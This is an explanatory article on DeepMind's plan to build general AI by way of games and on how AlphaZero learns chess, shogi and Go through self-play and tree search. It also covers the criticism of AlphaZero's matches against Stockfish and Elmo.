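# DeepMind's aim to "solve intelligence" and use it to solve everything else: AlphaZero as evidence, and its critics

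## The plan of DeepMind's founders and why it began with games

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its Google Brain research group to form Google DeepMind. The founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, and then to apply it to open problems in science and medicine. Hassabis summarizes the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

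Most of DeepMind's early results came from games. In December 2017 it presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without studying human games. It beat leading programs in all three. DeepMind described AlphaZero as a step towards general learning systems. Critics replied that mastering board games does not establish general intelligence, because these games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and most problems outside games have neither. AlphaZero's significance depends partly on what the founders were trying to do and why they expected games to help.

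### The founders

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, took up chess at four and by 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a feature in The Economist's magazine 1843. At 17 he led the development of the simulation game Theme Park. He then studied computer science at Cambridge, ran his own games studio until 2005, and took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. He told MIT Technology Review, in *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), that he had chosen to study brain functions for which no good algorithms existed.

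Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis met at UCL, came from the mathematical side of the field, and his doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence. Suleyman left Oxford University at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, worked for the Mayor of London, and later helped start a consultancy on social problems. According to the biographies on DeepMind's October 2016 web page *About Deep Mind*, he ran the company's applied work, including its health care projects.

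Legg and Hassabis were arguing for a brain-inspired route to AGI before the company existed. In a March 2010 seminar at Oxford, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, Legg (2010) argued that neuroscience offers useful design insights for AGI. Hassabis made a similar argument that August in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses and write them in software, rather than copy its wiring neuron by neuron, which he thought would take at least 50 years to produce AGI.

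Two days later he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on machines that could surpass human intelligence. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo in public for the first time. According to Hodson, the lecture was mainly a pretext for meeting Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, the company's entry in the British register at Companies House, shows that it was incorporated on 23 September 2010 under the placeholder name Friars 2022 Limited. It dropped that name on 15 November, the date Hodson gives for the official founding.

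### The wording of the plan

In a conversation at Stanford University (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis recalled taking a two-line business plan for DeepMind to British venture capitalists in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said that the plan confused people but that the founders meant it. Hodson also wrote in 2019 that DeepMind had the same mission at its founding. Both accounts were given many years later, and there is less evidence from 2010 itself. In the Kurzweil Library interview, Hassabis discussed how to reach AGI but not what to do with it afterwards.

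The two halves of the plan became public at different times. In May 2014, the abstract for Hassabis's UCL seminar *General Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2014) covered only progress "towards general AI" through general-purpose learning algorithms. That October, DeepMind's homepage, *Who We Are*, gave the company's mission only as "Solve Intelligence". The second half was public in substance by December, when Hassabis told MIT Technology Review that AI would speed up work on disease and other problems where progress was slow.

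The earliest dated report found so far of DeepMind's full mission, to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", is from IBTimes UK (2015). It covered a talk at Zeitgeist, a Google event, where Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme. A blog report of the same talk, 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), places it in May. Pitch documents from 2010 to 2013 could well show that the wording is older. Even without them, the May date shows that the founders did not devise the plan to suit their results at Go, because AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, did not beat a professional until October 2015.

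After that, the sentence appeared regularly. In a public lecture at Oxford in February 2016, Hassabis (2016) set it out in numbered steps. He conceded that the second step might seem fantastical and said he hoped to convince his audience that it followed naturally from the first. In an Observer profile the same year, he said he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems.

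The company's official wording has since moved away from the slogan. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, described the mission as unlocking answers to the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The content is much the same, but solving everything else is now the goal and solving intelligence is the means. By September 2025, the mission on the company's web page for Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* was "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which contains neither step. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the company might go back to the original.

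### What each step means

Hassabis used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI. He added at Stanford that the work would ideally also explain what intelligence is and help us understand the human mind, including creativity, dreaming and consciousness. These goals are separable, because a laboratory could build a very capable system and learn little about the brain from it.

Hassabis has defined AGI in two ways, the later one more demanding. In the 2016 lecture he emphasized design, describing AGI as a system built from the ground up to be flexible and adaptive, in which the same algorithms work across a wide range of tasks without adjustment. Generality by that standard comes in degrees, and he called his Atari-playing program a general AI within the confines of Atari games. A decade later, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google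 colleague, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and said that he had always defined it that way. He also proposed training a system on nothing later than 1910 to test whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another test he proposed is whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, in which AlphaGo had found a great new strategy.

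An algorithm that masters three board games makes some headway by the first version. By the second it has barely started.

The other half of the plan, "everything else", meant the large questions of science and medicine. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that physics had been his favourite subject at school and that he was drawn to questions such as the nature of time and of reality. There were too many for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help scientists with all of them. In 2016 he made a more practical argument, that climate, disease, energy and the economy had become so complex that even someone of Einstein's ability might struggle to master one and still have time to innovate. He now counts productivity gains as part of this half of the plan too.

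Generality links the two steps, because a system that can learn almost anything can be applied to almost any problem. This argument is reasonable, but the converse does not hold, since specialised programs can also solve scientific problems. DeepMind's best-known scientific success, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, is one of these. Solving a scientific problem is therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved intelligence.

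### Why games

DeepMind's main method was reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward. Hassabis described it in Oxford as a loop. An agent, which may be a robot or a program in a simulated world, observes its surroundings and builds a model of them from what it observes. It uses the model to predict what will happen next and picks the action that seems most likely to bring it closer to its goal. The action may change the surroundings, which produces a new observation, and the loop begins again.

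Hassabis said that if researchers could make reinforcement learning work perfectly, it would be sufficient for human-level general intelligence, because animals and people learn by it. He cited experiments on monkeys from the late 1990s, in which dopamine neurons behaved as one form of reinforcement learning predicts. The experiments are good evidence that brains use reinforcement learning, but not that they use nothing else. Later in the same lecture, Hassabis himself said that full intelligence would also need memory and other advances.

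When DeepMind started, reinforcement learning worked mostly on toy problems such as finding a path through a small grid. To scale it up, the company combined it with neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, arranged in layers. Training changes those values gradually to improve the network's outputs, and the network learns patterns that no programmer wrote down.

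A learning agent also needs somewhere to learn. The founders believed that a thinking machine has to grow out of a rich stream of sensory experience, a belief that leads many researchers to build robots. DeepMind chose games instead, for several reasons that Hassabis has repeated over the years:

- Games are self-contained, and people designed them to challenge other people.
- An agent can practise in them without limit and without danger, and thousands of copies can practise at once. For a small company with little data of its own, this mattered a great deal.
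- Most games have a score or a clear winner, so researchers can tell at once whether a change to an algorithm has helped. Hassabis thought such waypoints essential for a project with a very distant goal.
- Outsiders wrote the games. AI researchers often devise their own tests, he argued, and unconsciously favour tests that suit their algorithms.

His one condition was that the agent receive only what a player could perceive, because access to the game's internal workings would amount to cheating.

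The point about outsiders is only partly convincing, because although DeepMind did not design Go or the Atari games, it did choose them, and a laboratory committed to reinforcement learning has good reason to choose games with a clear score. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously that they doubted the company could reach AGI this way. They said the real world seldom provides a simple reward, such as a game score, and that the focus on simulated environments made this problem harder to tackle.

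Hassabis has in effect turned the same features into a rule for choosing scientific problems. In the interview published under his and Manyika's byline, he listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for current techniques: a vast space of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Go meets all three almost perfectly. Hassabis thinks many other problems do too, and much of the disagreement about AlphaZero is about how many.

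Chess, shogi and Go are also games of perfect information, which makes them easier to handle than most situations in life. Every player sees the whole state of the game at all times, unlike in poker, where players hide their cards.

### From Pong to AlphaZero

DeepMind began with Pong, one of the simplest video games. It has two bats and a ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The researchers gave their program only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, while the game's built-in opponent had direct access to the ball's position. For months the program lost 21–0. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the company's money had been running out and that he had wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. The program eventually won a point, then many points, then whole games.

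The resulting system, DQN, learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the instruction to maximise the score, according to Google DeepMind's history of the company. DeepMind used the same settings for every game but trained a new network for each. Hassabis's favourite example was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. After 300 games the program played about as well as any person. After another 200 it had learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball in behind the wall, a strategy its developers did not know. Hodson added that if someone had moved the bat slightly higher on the screen, the program would have failed until it had played thousands more rounds, a caveat Hassabis tended to leave out.

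DQN mostly reacted to what was on the screen and did little long-term planning. Hassabis said DeepMind took on Go because it requires planning as well as pattern recognition. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions and, by his figures, about 200 possible moves in an average position, compared with about 20 in chess. A chess programmer can estimate roughly who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, but this doesn't work in Go because every stone is worth the same.

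AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves in 100,000 games between strong amateurs. It then improved through self-play, in which a program learns from games it plays against itself. After millions of these games, the improved network beat the original 80 per cent of the time. DeepMind then had it play 30 million more games against itself and used positions from them to train another network to estimate who was winning. The later programs relied on self-play far more heavily.

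| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | DQN learns to play Atari games from pixels |
| February 2015 | The journal *Nature* publishes the DQN results on 49 games |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 in Seoul |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which learns Go by self-play without any human games |
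| December 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which applies one algorithm to chess, shogi and Go |
| December 2018 | The journal *Science* publishes the full AlphaZero paper |

Google DeepMind describes AlphaZero and its successor MuZero as "increasingly general", and in one sense this is accurate, since each new program needed less human guidance or covered more games. In the Seoul match, AlphaGo played strategies that nobody had found in the long history of the game. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had been waiting for a sign of this kind before using AI for science, and that work on AlphaFold began as soon as the team got home.

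### Deep Blue and Kasparov

In 1997, while Hassabis was an undergraduate, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hassabis told his Oxford audience that Kasparov had impressed him more than Deep Blue had, because he could compete almost equally with a machine of enormous computing power and could also speak several languages, drive a car and tie his shoelaces. Deep Blue could not even have played noughts and crosses without a complete rewrite, because its algorithms were of no use for any other game. Hassabis made the same comparison at Stanford ten years later and concluded that something was missing from Deep Blue.

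His remark contains two tests. The first is whether a system can learn a new game without being reprogrammed. Deep Blue could not, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can within a certain range, since DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. The second is whether the player can do anything besides play, and AlphaZero, like Deep Blue, cannot hold a conversation or drive a car. DeepMind also had to train a separate network from scratch for each game, so the network trained on chess cannot play Go, whereas Kasparov used the same brain for everything he did.

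Whether AlphaZero supplied what Deep Blue lacked therefore depends on whether one judges the learning method or the trained player. Hassabis has always emphasised the method. He said at Stanford that reaching champion level at Go was "an aside" and that the aim was to find an approach that might carry over to other domains. That is a fair way to judge a research programme, but it means that even a crushing win at a board game is not enough to show that the method succeeded.

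### The sale to Google and the change of leadership

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It never disclosed the price, which press reports put between £300 million and £400 million. DeepMind still had cash, and Hodson writes that Hassabis had sketched a business model in which the company would pay for its research by designing games. Google offered far more money and computing power. It also accepted unusual terms. According to a source familiar with the deal, the two companies signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI technology DeepMind might create. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

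The founders wanted more independence from Google than this. According to people who knew of the efforts, Hassabis tried to make DeepMind a standalone unit within Alphabet in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under that new holding company. Alphabet's executives refused because they considered AI too important to the group. In 2017 he and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google, but this plan also failed. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman left DeepMind for a post at Google in December 2019. The merger with Google Brain in 2023 ended any prospect of separation, but it also put Hassabis in charge of a much larger organisation with commercial products to deliver.

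He held that job for three years. On 5 August 2026 the company announced that he would step down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on DQN and later became chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models, and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. At the time, the next flagship Gemini model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors. Hassabis kept the two subjects of the original plan, AGI strategy and the scientific uses of AI, and told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

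## How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero starts learning a game with a neural network whose adjustable values are random, so at first it plays randomly. It plays against itself, choosing each move with a search that the network guides, and records which moves the search preferred in each position and how the game ended. Training then adjusts the network to predict both more accurately. The program repeats this cycle many times, using the adjusted network for the next games.

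Most of the details come from two DeepMind papers by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* is a 2017 preprint, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* is the full version, published in *Science* a year later.

### Turning a position into numbers

A neural network works only on numbers, so the designers represented the board as a stack of number grids, called planes, each the size of the board. In chess, one plane has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Eleven more planes do the same for the player's other pieces and for the opponent's, and two record whether the position has occurred before, making 14 planes for one position. The input covers the current position and the seven before it, which takes 112 planes. Seven more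 record the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress, bringing the total to 119. Shogi needs 362 planes, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board, and Go needs only 17.

The earlier positions matter because the current position does not always determine which moves are legal. Go, for example, forbids some moves that repeat an earlier position, and nobody can identify those moves from the current stones alone.

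AlphaZero also has to encode moves. In chess, the network's output has 73 entries for each of the 64 squares from which a piece might move: 56 for moves along a row, column or diagonal, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. This gives 4,672 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position. The program uses the rules to set the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. Shogi has 11,259 possible moves in this scheme. Go has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The encoding seems to matter little, since a plain list of moves for chess and shogi gave almost the same final result, although training was slightly slower.

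### The network

The network is a function that takes a position and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the encoded position. The policy, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. A value of 0 can therefore mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style program by other developers, distinguishes these cases by predicting win, draw and loss separately, according to its *Alphazero Primer*.

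AlphaZero's network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board. Straka's lecture *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero* (2024) describes an initial layer followed by 19 blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The network then splits into two short branches, one for the policy and one for the value.

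The original AlphaGo used separate networks for these two jobs, and DeepMind merged them in AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the change in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and found that it made the program about 600 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The merged network took less computation to run, but they attributed most of the gain to a single representation of the board that had to serve both jobs.

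### Searching from the current position

The policy is only a first impression. Before each move in training, AlphaZero checks it with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions that the search has reached through that move. It then runs 800 simulations, each with three steps:

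1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each turn until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network on the new position to get p and v. If the game is over there, use the actual result instead of v.
3. Go back along the path, add one to each N and update each Q. A good position for one player is bad for the other, so the value changes sign at every turn.

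Older programs of this kind, including AlphaGo, also evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end. The "Monte Carlo" in the name comes from this practice. AlphaZero relies on its network's estimate of the position's value instead.

The score in the first step is

score = Q + C · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

where N(parent) is the number of visits to the position in which the player is choosing. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. It is large for moves that the network considers likely and shrinks as the search visits them. Because the parent's count keeps rising, a neglected move slowly regains its bonus and eventually gets another look.

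C sets the weight given to exploration. In DeepMind's pseudocode, which the GitHub user erenon (2018) reposted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, C starts at 1.25 and rises to only about 1.29 after 800 visits. Straka notes that DeepMind published no experiments to support these constants.

Suppose that a position has had 15 visits, C is 1.25, and there are three legal moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
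|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.25 × 0.6 × √15 / 11 ≈ 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.25 × 0.3 × √15 / 5 ≈ 0.29 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 × 0.1 × √15 / 2 ≈ 0.24 | 0.24 |

The search explores B next, although the network gave A twice the probability. If the new position is worth 0.20 to the player, B's average stays the same, its score falls only to 0.45, and the search visits it again. If instead the opponent has a strong reply and the new position is worth −0.6, B's average drops to 0.04 and its score to 0.29. The search then explores A, whose score is now 0.37.

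### Choosing a move and recording the game

After the simulations, AlphaZero chooses its move by visit count rather than by Q, which can be unreliable for a move with few visits. Each move's share of the visits is its search probability, and the list of these probabilities is called π.

If the three averages in the example stayed at 0.10, 0.20 and 0 for all 800 simulations, the selection rule would give A about 180 visits, B about 605 and C about 15. The network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search probabilities would be roughly 0.22, 0.76 and 0.02, making B the most probable move instead of A.

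AlphaZero needs variety in its training games, because identical games would teach it nothing new. For the first 30 moves of each game it picks moves at random in proportion to π, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25 per cent. The search can then try moves to which the network gave a low probability, and still reject them if they are bad.

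At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position of the game with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that π is available as soon as each search ends, but z is known only when the game ends. A single result therefore has to serve as the value target for every position in a game, including those where the eventual loser was ahead.

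### Updating the network

Training takes batches of 4,096 positions from the latest million games and adjusts the network's values, which the papers write as θ, to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the value error. If the player to move went on to win, z is 1, and a prediction of v = 0.2 gives an error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Raising v to 0.5 would reduce the error to 0.25. A single result may mislead, since players sometimes win from bad positions after an opponent's mistake. But over many similar positions, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average result, which is what v is meant to estimate.

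The second term compares the network's policy with the search. It is calculated by multiplying each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adding up the products and reversing the sign. The term is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that got a high probability from the search. In the three-move example it is about 1.07. It would fall to its minimum of 0.62 if the network matched the search exactly. The minimum is above zero because the search divided its visits among several moves.

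The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable values, multiplied by a small constant c, which is 0.0001 in the pseudocode. It discourages large values, which reduces the risk that the network learns quirks of its training games instead of patterns that hold more generally.

For each game, DeepMind made 700,000 of these updates. The chess network learned from 44 million games of self-play.

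### Why the network and the search improve each other

The network can improve by learning to copy a search that it guides itself, because the search uses information that the network's first estimate lacks. The search applies the rules to see where each move leads, and when it reaches the end of a game it uses the true result. It also averages many evaluations. The 2017 preprint argues that a neural network's errors tend to cancel out in such an average, whereas the search in traditional chess programs, which relies on the best line for each side, can carry the largest error to the top of the search tree.

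Search makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero at chess with and without search. In its tournament, the policy alone reached a rating of 1,777, the value alone 1,992, and the full program 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. These ratings are on a different scale from AlphaGo Zero's.

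These figures come from trained programs, so they show that search helps a player choose moves, but they do not directly show that it improves learning. An experiment with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, gives more direct evidence. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a version without search on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, using a standard learning rule in place of the search targets. It learned more slowly than the version with search and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspected that search gave a stronger learning signal, although the two versions also differed in what the network had to predict.

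Five months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) described a similar method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on the board game Hex. They called the search the expert and the network its apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, and its fast predictions then improve the search.

It is possible to state more exactly what the search does to the policy. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the list of probabilities y that maximises

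Q · y − λ · KL(p, y)

The first part is the average value of the moves under y. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy p, where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The weight λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows, from about 0.27 after 15 visits to about 0.04 after 800 in the three-move example. The network's policy therefore dominates at first, and the move values found by the search gradually outweigh it.

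This result also explains why the algorithm is weaker with few simulations per legal move. The search may never try some moves, and the target cannot improve for a move that has not been tried. AlphaZero's 800 simulations come to more than 25 per legal move in a typical chess position, but only three or four in Go. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution and outperformed the original algorithm on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations.

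More search does not always improve learning, however, because it takes computing time from other parts of training. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on a small 9×9 Go board with 2 to 64 simulations per move and a fixed total budget. AlphaZero learned most efficiently with about eight, because longer searches allowed fewer network updates. Another method tested in the paper learned even faster than AlphaZero.

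AlphaZero's training does not guarantee improvement. The main condition, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), is that the value estimates used in the search must be accurate enough. If they are poor, the search may prefer the wrong moves, and the network will learn to copy them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined this problem in Connect Four and Chomp, two simple games in which researchers can check moves against perfect play. Extra training signals brought the program much closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp, which suggests that the standard training targets were limiting its play.

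### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero already had the combined network, the search and training by self-play. The changes in AlphaZero mostly removed features that suited only Go:

- **Expected result.** AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough for Go because a game ends in a win or a loss. Chess and shogi also have draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result.
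- **No board symmetry.** A Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board. AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight, and it also rotated or reflected positions at random during search. AlphaZero does neither, because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board.
- **One continuously updated network.** AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best player so far. A new version had to win more than 55 per cent of a 400-game test before it took over. AlphaZero has no such test and always plays with the latest network.
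- **Shared settings.** DeepMind used an automatic procedure to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go. AlphaZero uses the same settings for all three games, with a few exceptions.

Because AlphaZero did not use the Go board's symmetry, it got only one training position from data that would have given AlphaGo Zero eight. DeepMind used the same architecture for all three games, although it still suits Go somewhat better than the others. Convolutional layers detect local patterns that mean the same anywhere on the board, which fits Go's rules well. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn's options depend on its row.

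### What the three games share

AlphaZero uses the same learning algorithm, search and main network body for chess, shogi and Go. Most settings are also the same, including the 800 simulations per move and the training batch size. The *Science* paper lists two exceptions. DeepMind scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, and it used a different schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network. In the pseudocode, the rate starts at 0.2 for chess and shogi and at 0.02 for Go. The pseudocode also sets the maximum game length at 722 moves for Go and 512 for the other two games.

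Each game has its own rules and its own encodings of positions and moves. The first layer of the network and the end of its policy branch therefore differ in size between games, even though the paper describes the architecture as the same.

Each game also has its own trained network, so nothing that AlphaZero learned from chess helped it with shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called this an ability "to learn each game afresh" in *AlphaZero*, an article on DeepMind's website. The chess network could not accept a Go position, because its input is 119 planes of 8×8 squares and a Go position is encoded as 17 planes of 19×19. To teach AlphaZero a fourth board game, a programmer would have to supply the rules and both encodings, adjust a setting or two, and train a new network from scratch, but could keep the same learning algorithm.

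## The matches against other programs and what DeepMind concluded from them

DeepMind measured AlphaZero's strength by playing it against Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in Go. Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), and Elmo had won the 2017 Computer Shogi Association championship. The first results, published in a December 2017 preprint, drew complaints about the match conditions. The *Science* paper a year later reported longer matches under conditions that suited Stockfish better.

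### The first match with Stockfish

Silver and colleagues reported in the preprint that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, with one minute for each move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in half the games and won 25 of them. Against Elmo it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, and it beat AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games.

DeepMind also had AlphaZero and Stockfish play 100 games from each of the 12 openings people play most. Over these 1,200 games AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. It won more games than it lost in every opening, although as Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence it won three and lost seven. The losses show that Stockfish could beat AlphaZero, at least from positions AlphaZero had not chosen.

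Leading players were impressed, but some doubted the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published their reactions together with a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of the original authors of Stockfish. Romstad thought the score meant little, for these reasons:

- Stockfish's developers had worked hard on making it spend extra time at critical moments. With exactly one minute for every move, it could not do so.
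- The version was a year old.
- It ran 64 search threads in parallel, far more than its developers had tested properly.
- It had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, where it stores positions it has already examined. This was much too little for so many threads.

Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under more normal conditions. The researcher José Camacho Collados made a similar complaint about the clock in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), pointing out that most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game.

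Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a library of prepared first moves. He called the match "dishonest" in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, though he thought AlphaZero would have won anyway by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who advised the developers of the rival engine Komodo, also criticised the lack of an opening book.

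Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. This confuses training with play. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on thousands of tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks, but in the match it ran on a single machine with four of them. Stockfish's machine, which ran 64 threads, was also more powerful than an ordinary laptop. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and there is no obvious way to equalise the hardware, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero depends on them or on similar chips.

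### The longer matches of 2018

For the *Science* paper, DeepMind gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had at the TCEC. It also had 32 gigabytes of hash memory and tables of perfect endgame play, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6.

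They ran further matches to check whether the result depended on the opening, the version of Stockfish or the clock:

| Game | Opponent and conditions | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 1,000 games | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Chess | Stockfish, from common human openings | Ahead in every opening |
| Chess | Stockfish, from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final stage | Clear win |
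| Chess | Development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018 | Clear win |
| Chess | Stockfish with a strong opening book | Clear win, with more losses |
| Chess | Stockfish, with AlphaZero on a tenth of the time | Win |
| Shogi | Elmo | 91.2% of games won |
| Shogi | Elmo, with AlphaZero on a hundredth of the time | 46% of games won |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 61% of games won |

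Romstad's prediction about draws was right. Their share rose from 72 to 84 per cent. The effect on AlphaZero's lead is easier to see on the Elo scale, where a player who scores a fraction s of the available points, with a draw counting as half, is ahead by

400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match, a lead of 100 Elo points, and 57.45 per cent in the second, a lead of 52. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero between the matches. But it suggests that the critics were right that the 2017 match exaggerated AlphaZero's margin, and that Nakamura was right that AlphaZero would still win.

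The opening-book match is harder to interpret. Pete noted that Stockfish won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black, and the book may well have helped. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero also lost some games because they made it choose some of its opening moves at random, so that the programs wouldn't repeat the same games.

The matches with unequal thinking time are evidence in the dispute over hardware. Cutting AlphaZero's time to a tenth is much like running it on a machine ten times slower. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so with a tenth of the time it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, and it still won. According to Pete, Stockfish beat AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as long to think. AlphaZero's hardware advantage would therefore have had to be well over tenfold to explain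 the result by itself.

In shogi, AlphaZero also beat Elmo at the faster pace of the 2017 championship, with ten minutes per game and ten seconds per move, and it beat another leading program, Aperyqhapaq.

The evidence is weaker in Go, where AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps over three days. DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million steps over 40 days. The match shows that AlphaZero, without using the symmetry of the Go board, could beat a predecessor trained for the same number of steps. It does not support the statement by Silver and colleagues on DeepMind's blog that AlphaZero became the strongest player in history at all three games. For Go, that would have required a match against the 40-day version.

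AlphaZero did not play people in any of these matches. VentureBeat explained that DeepMind called AlphaZero's play superhuman because Stockfish and Elmo had already beaten top human players.

### What the training cost

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the self-play games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to generate the chess games, seven years for shogi and 178 years for Go.

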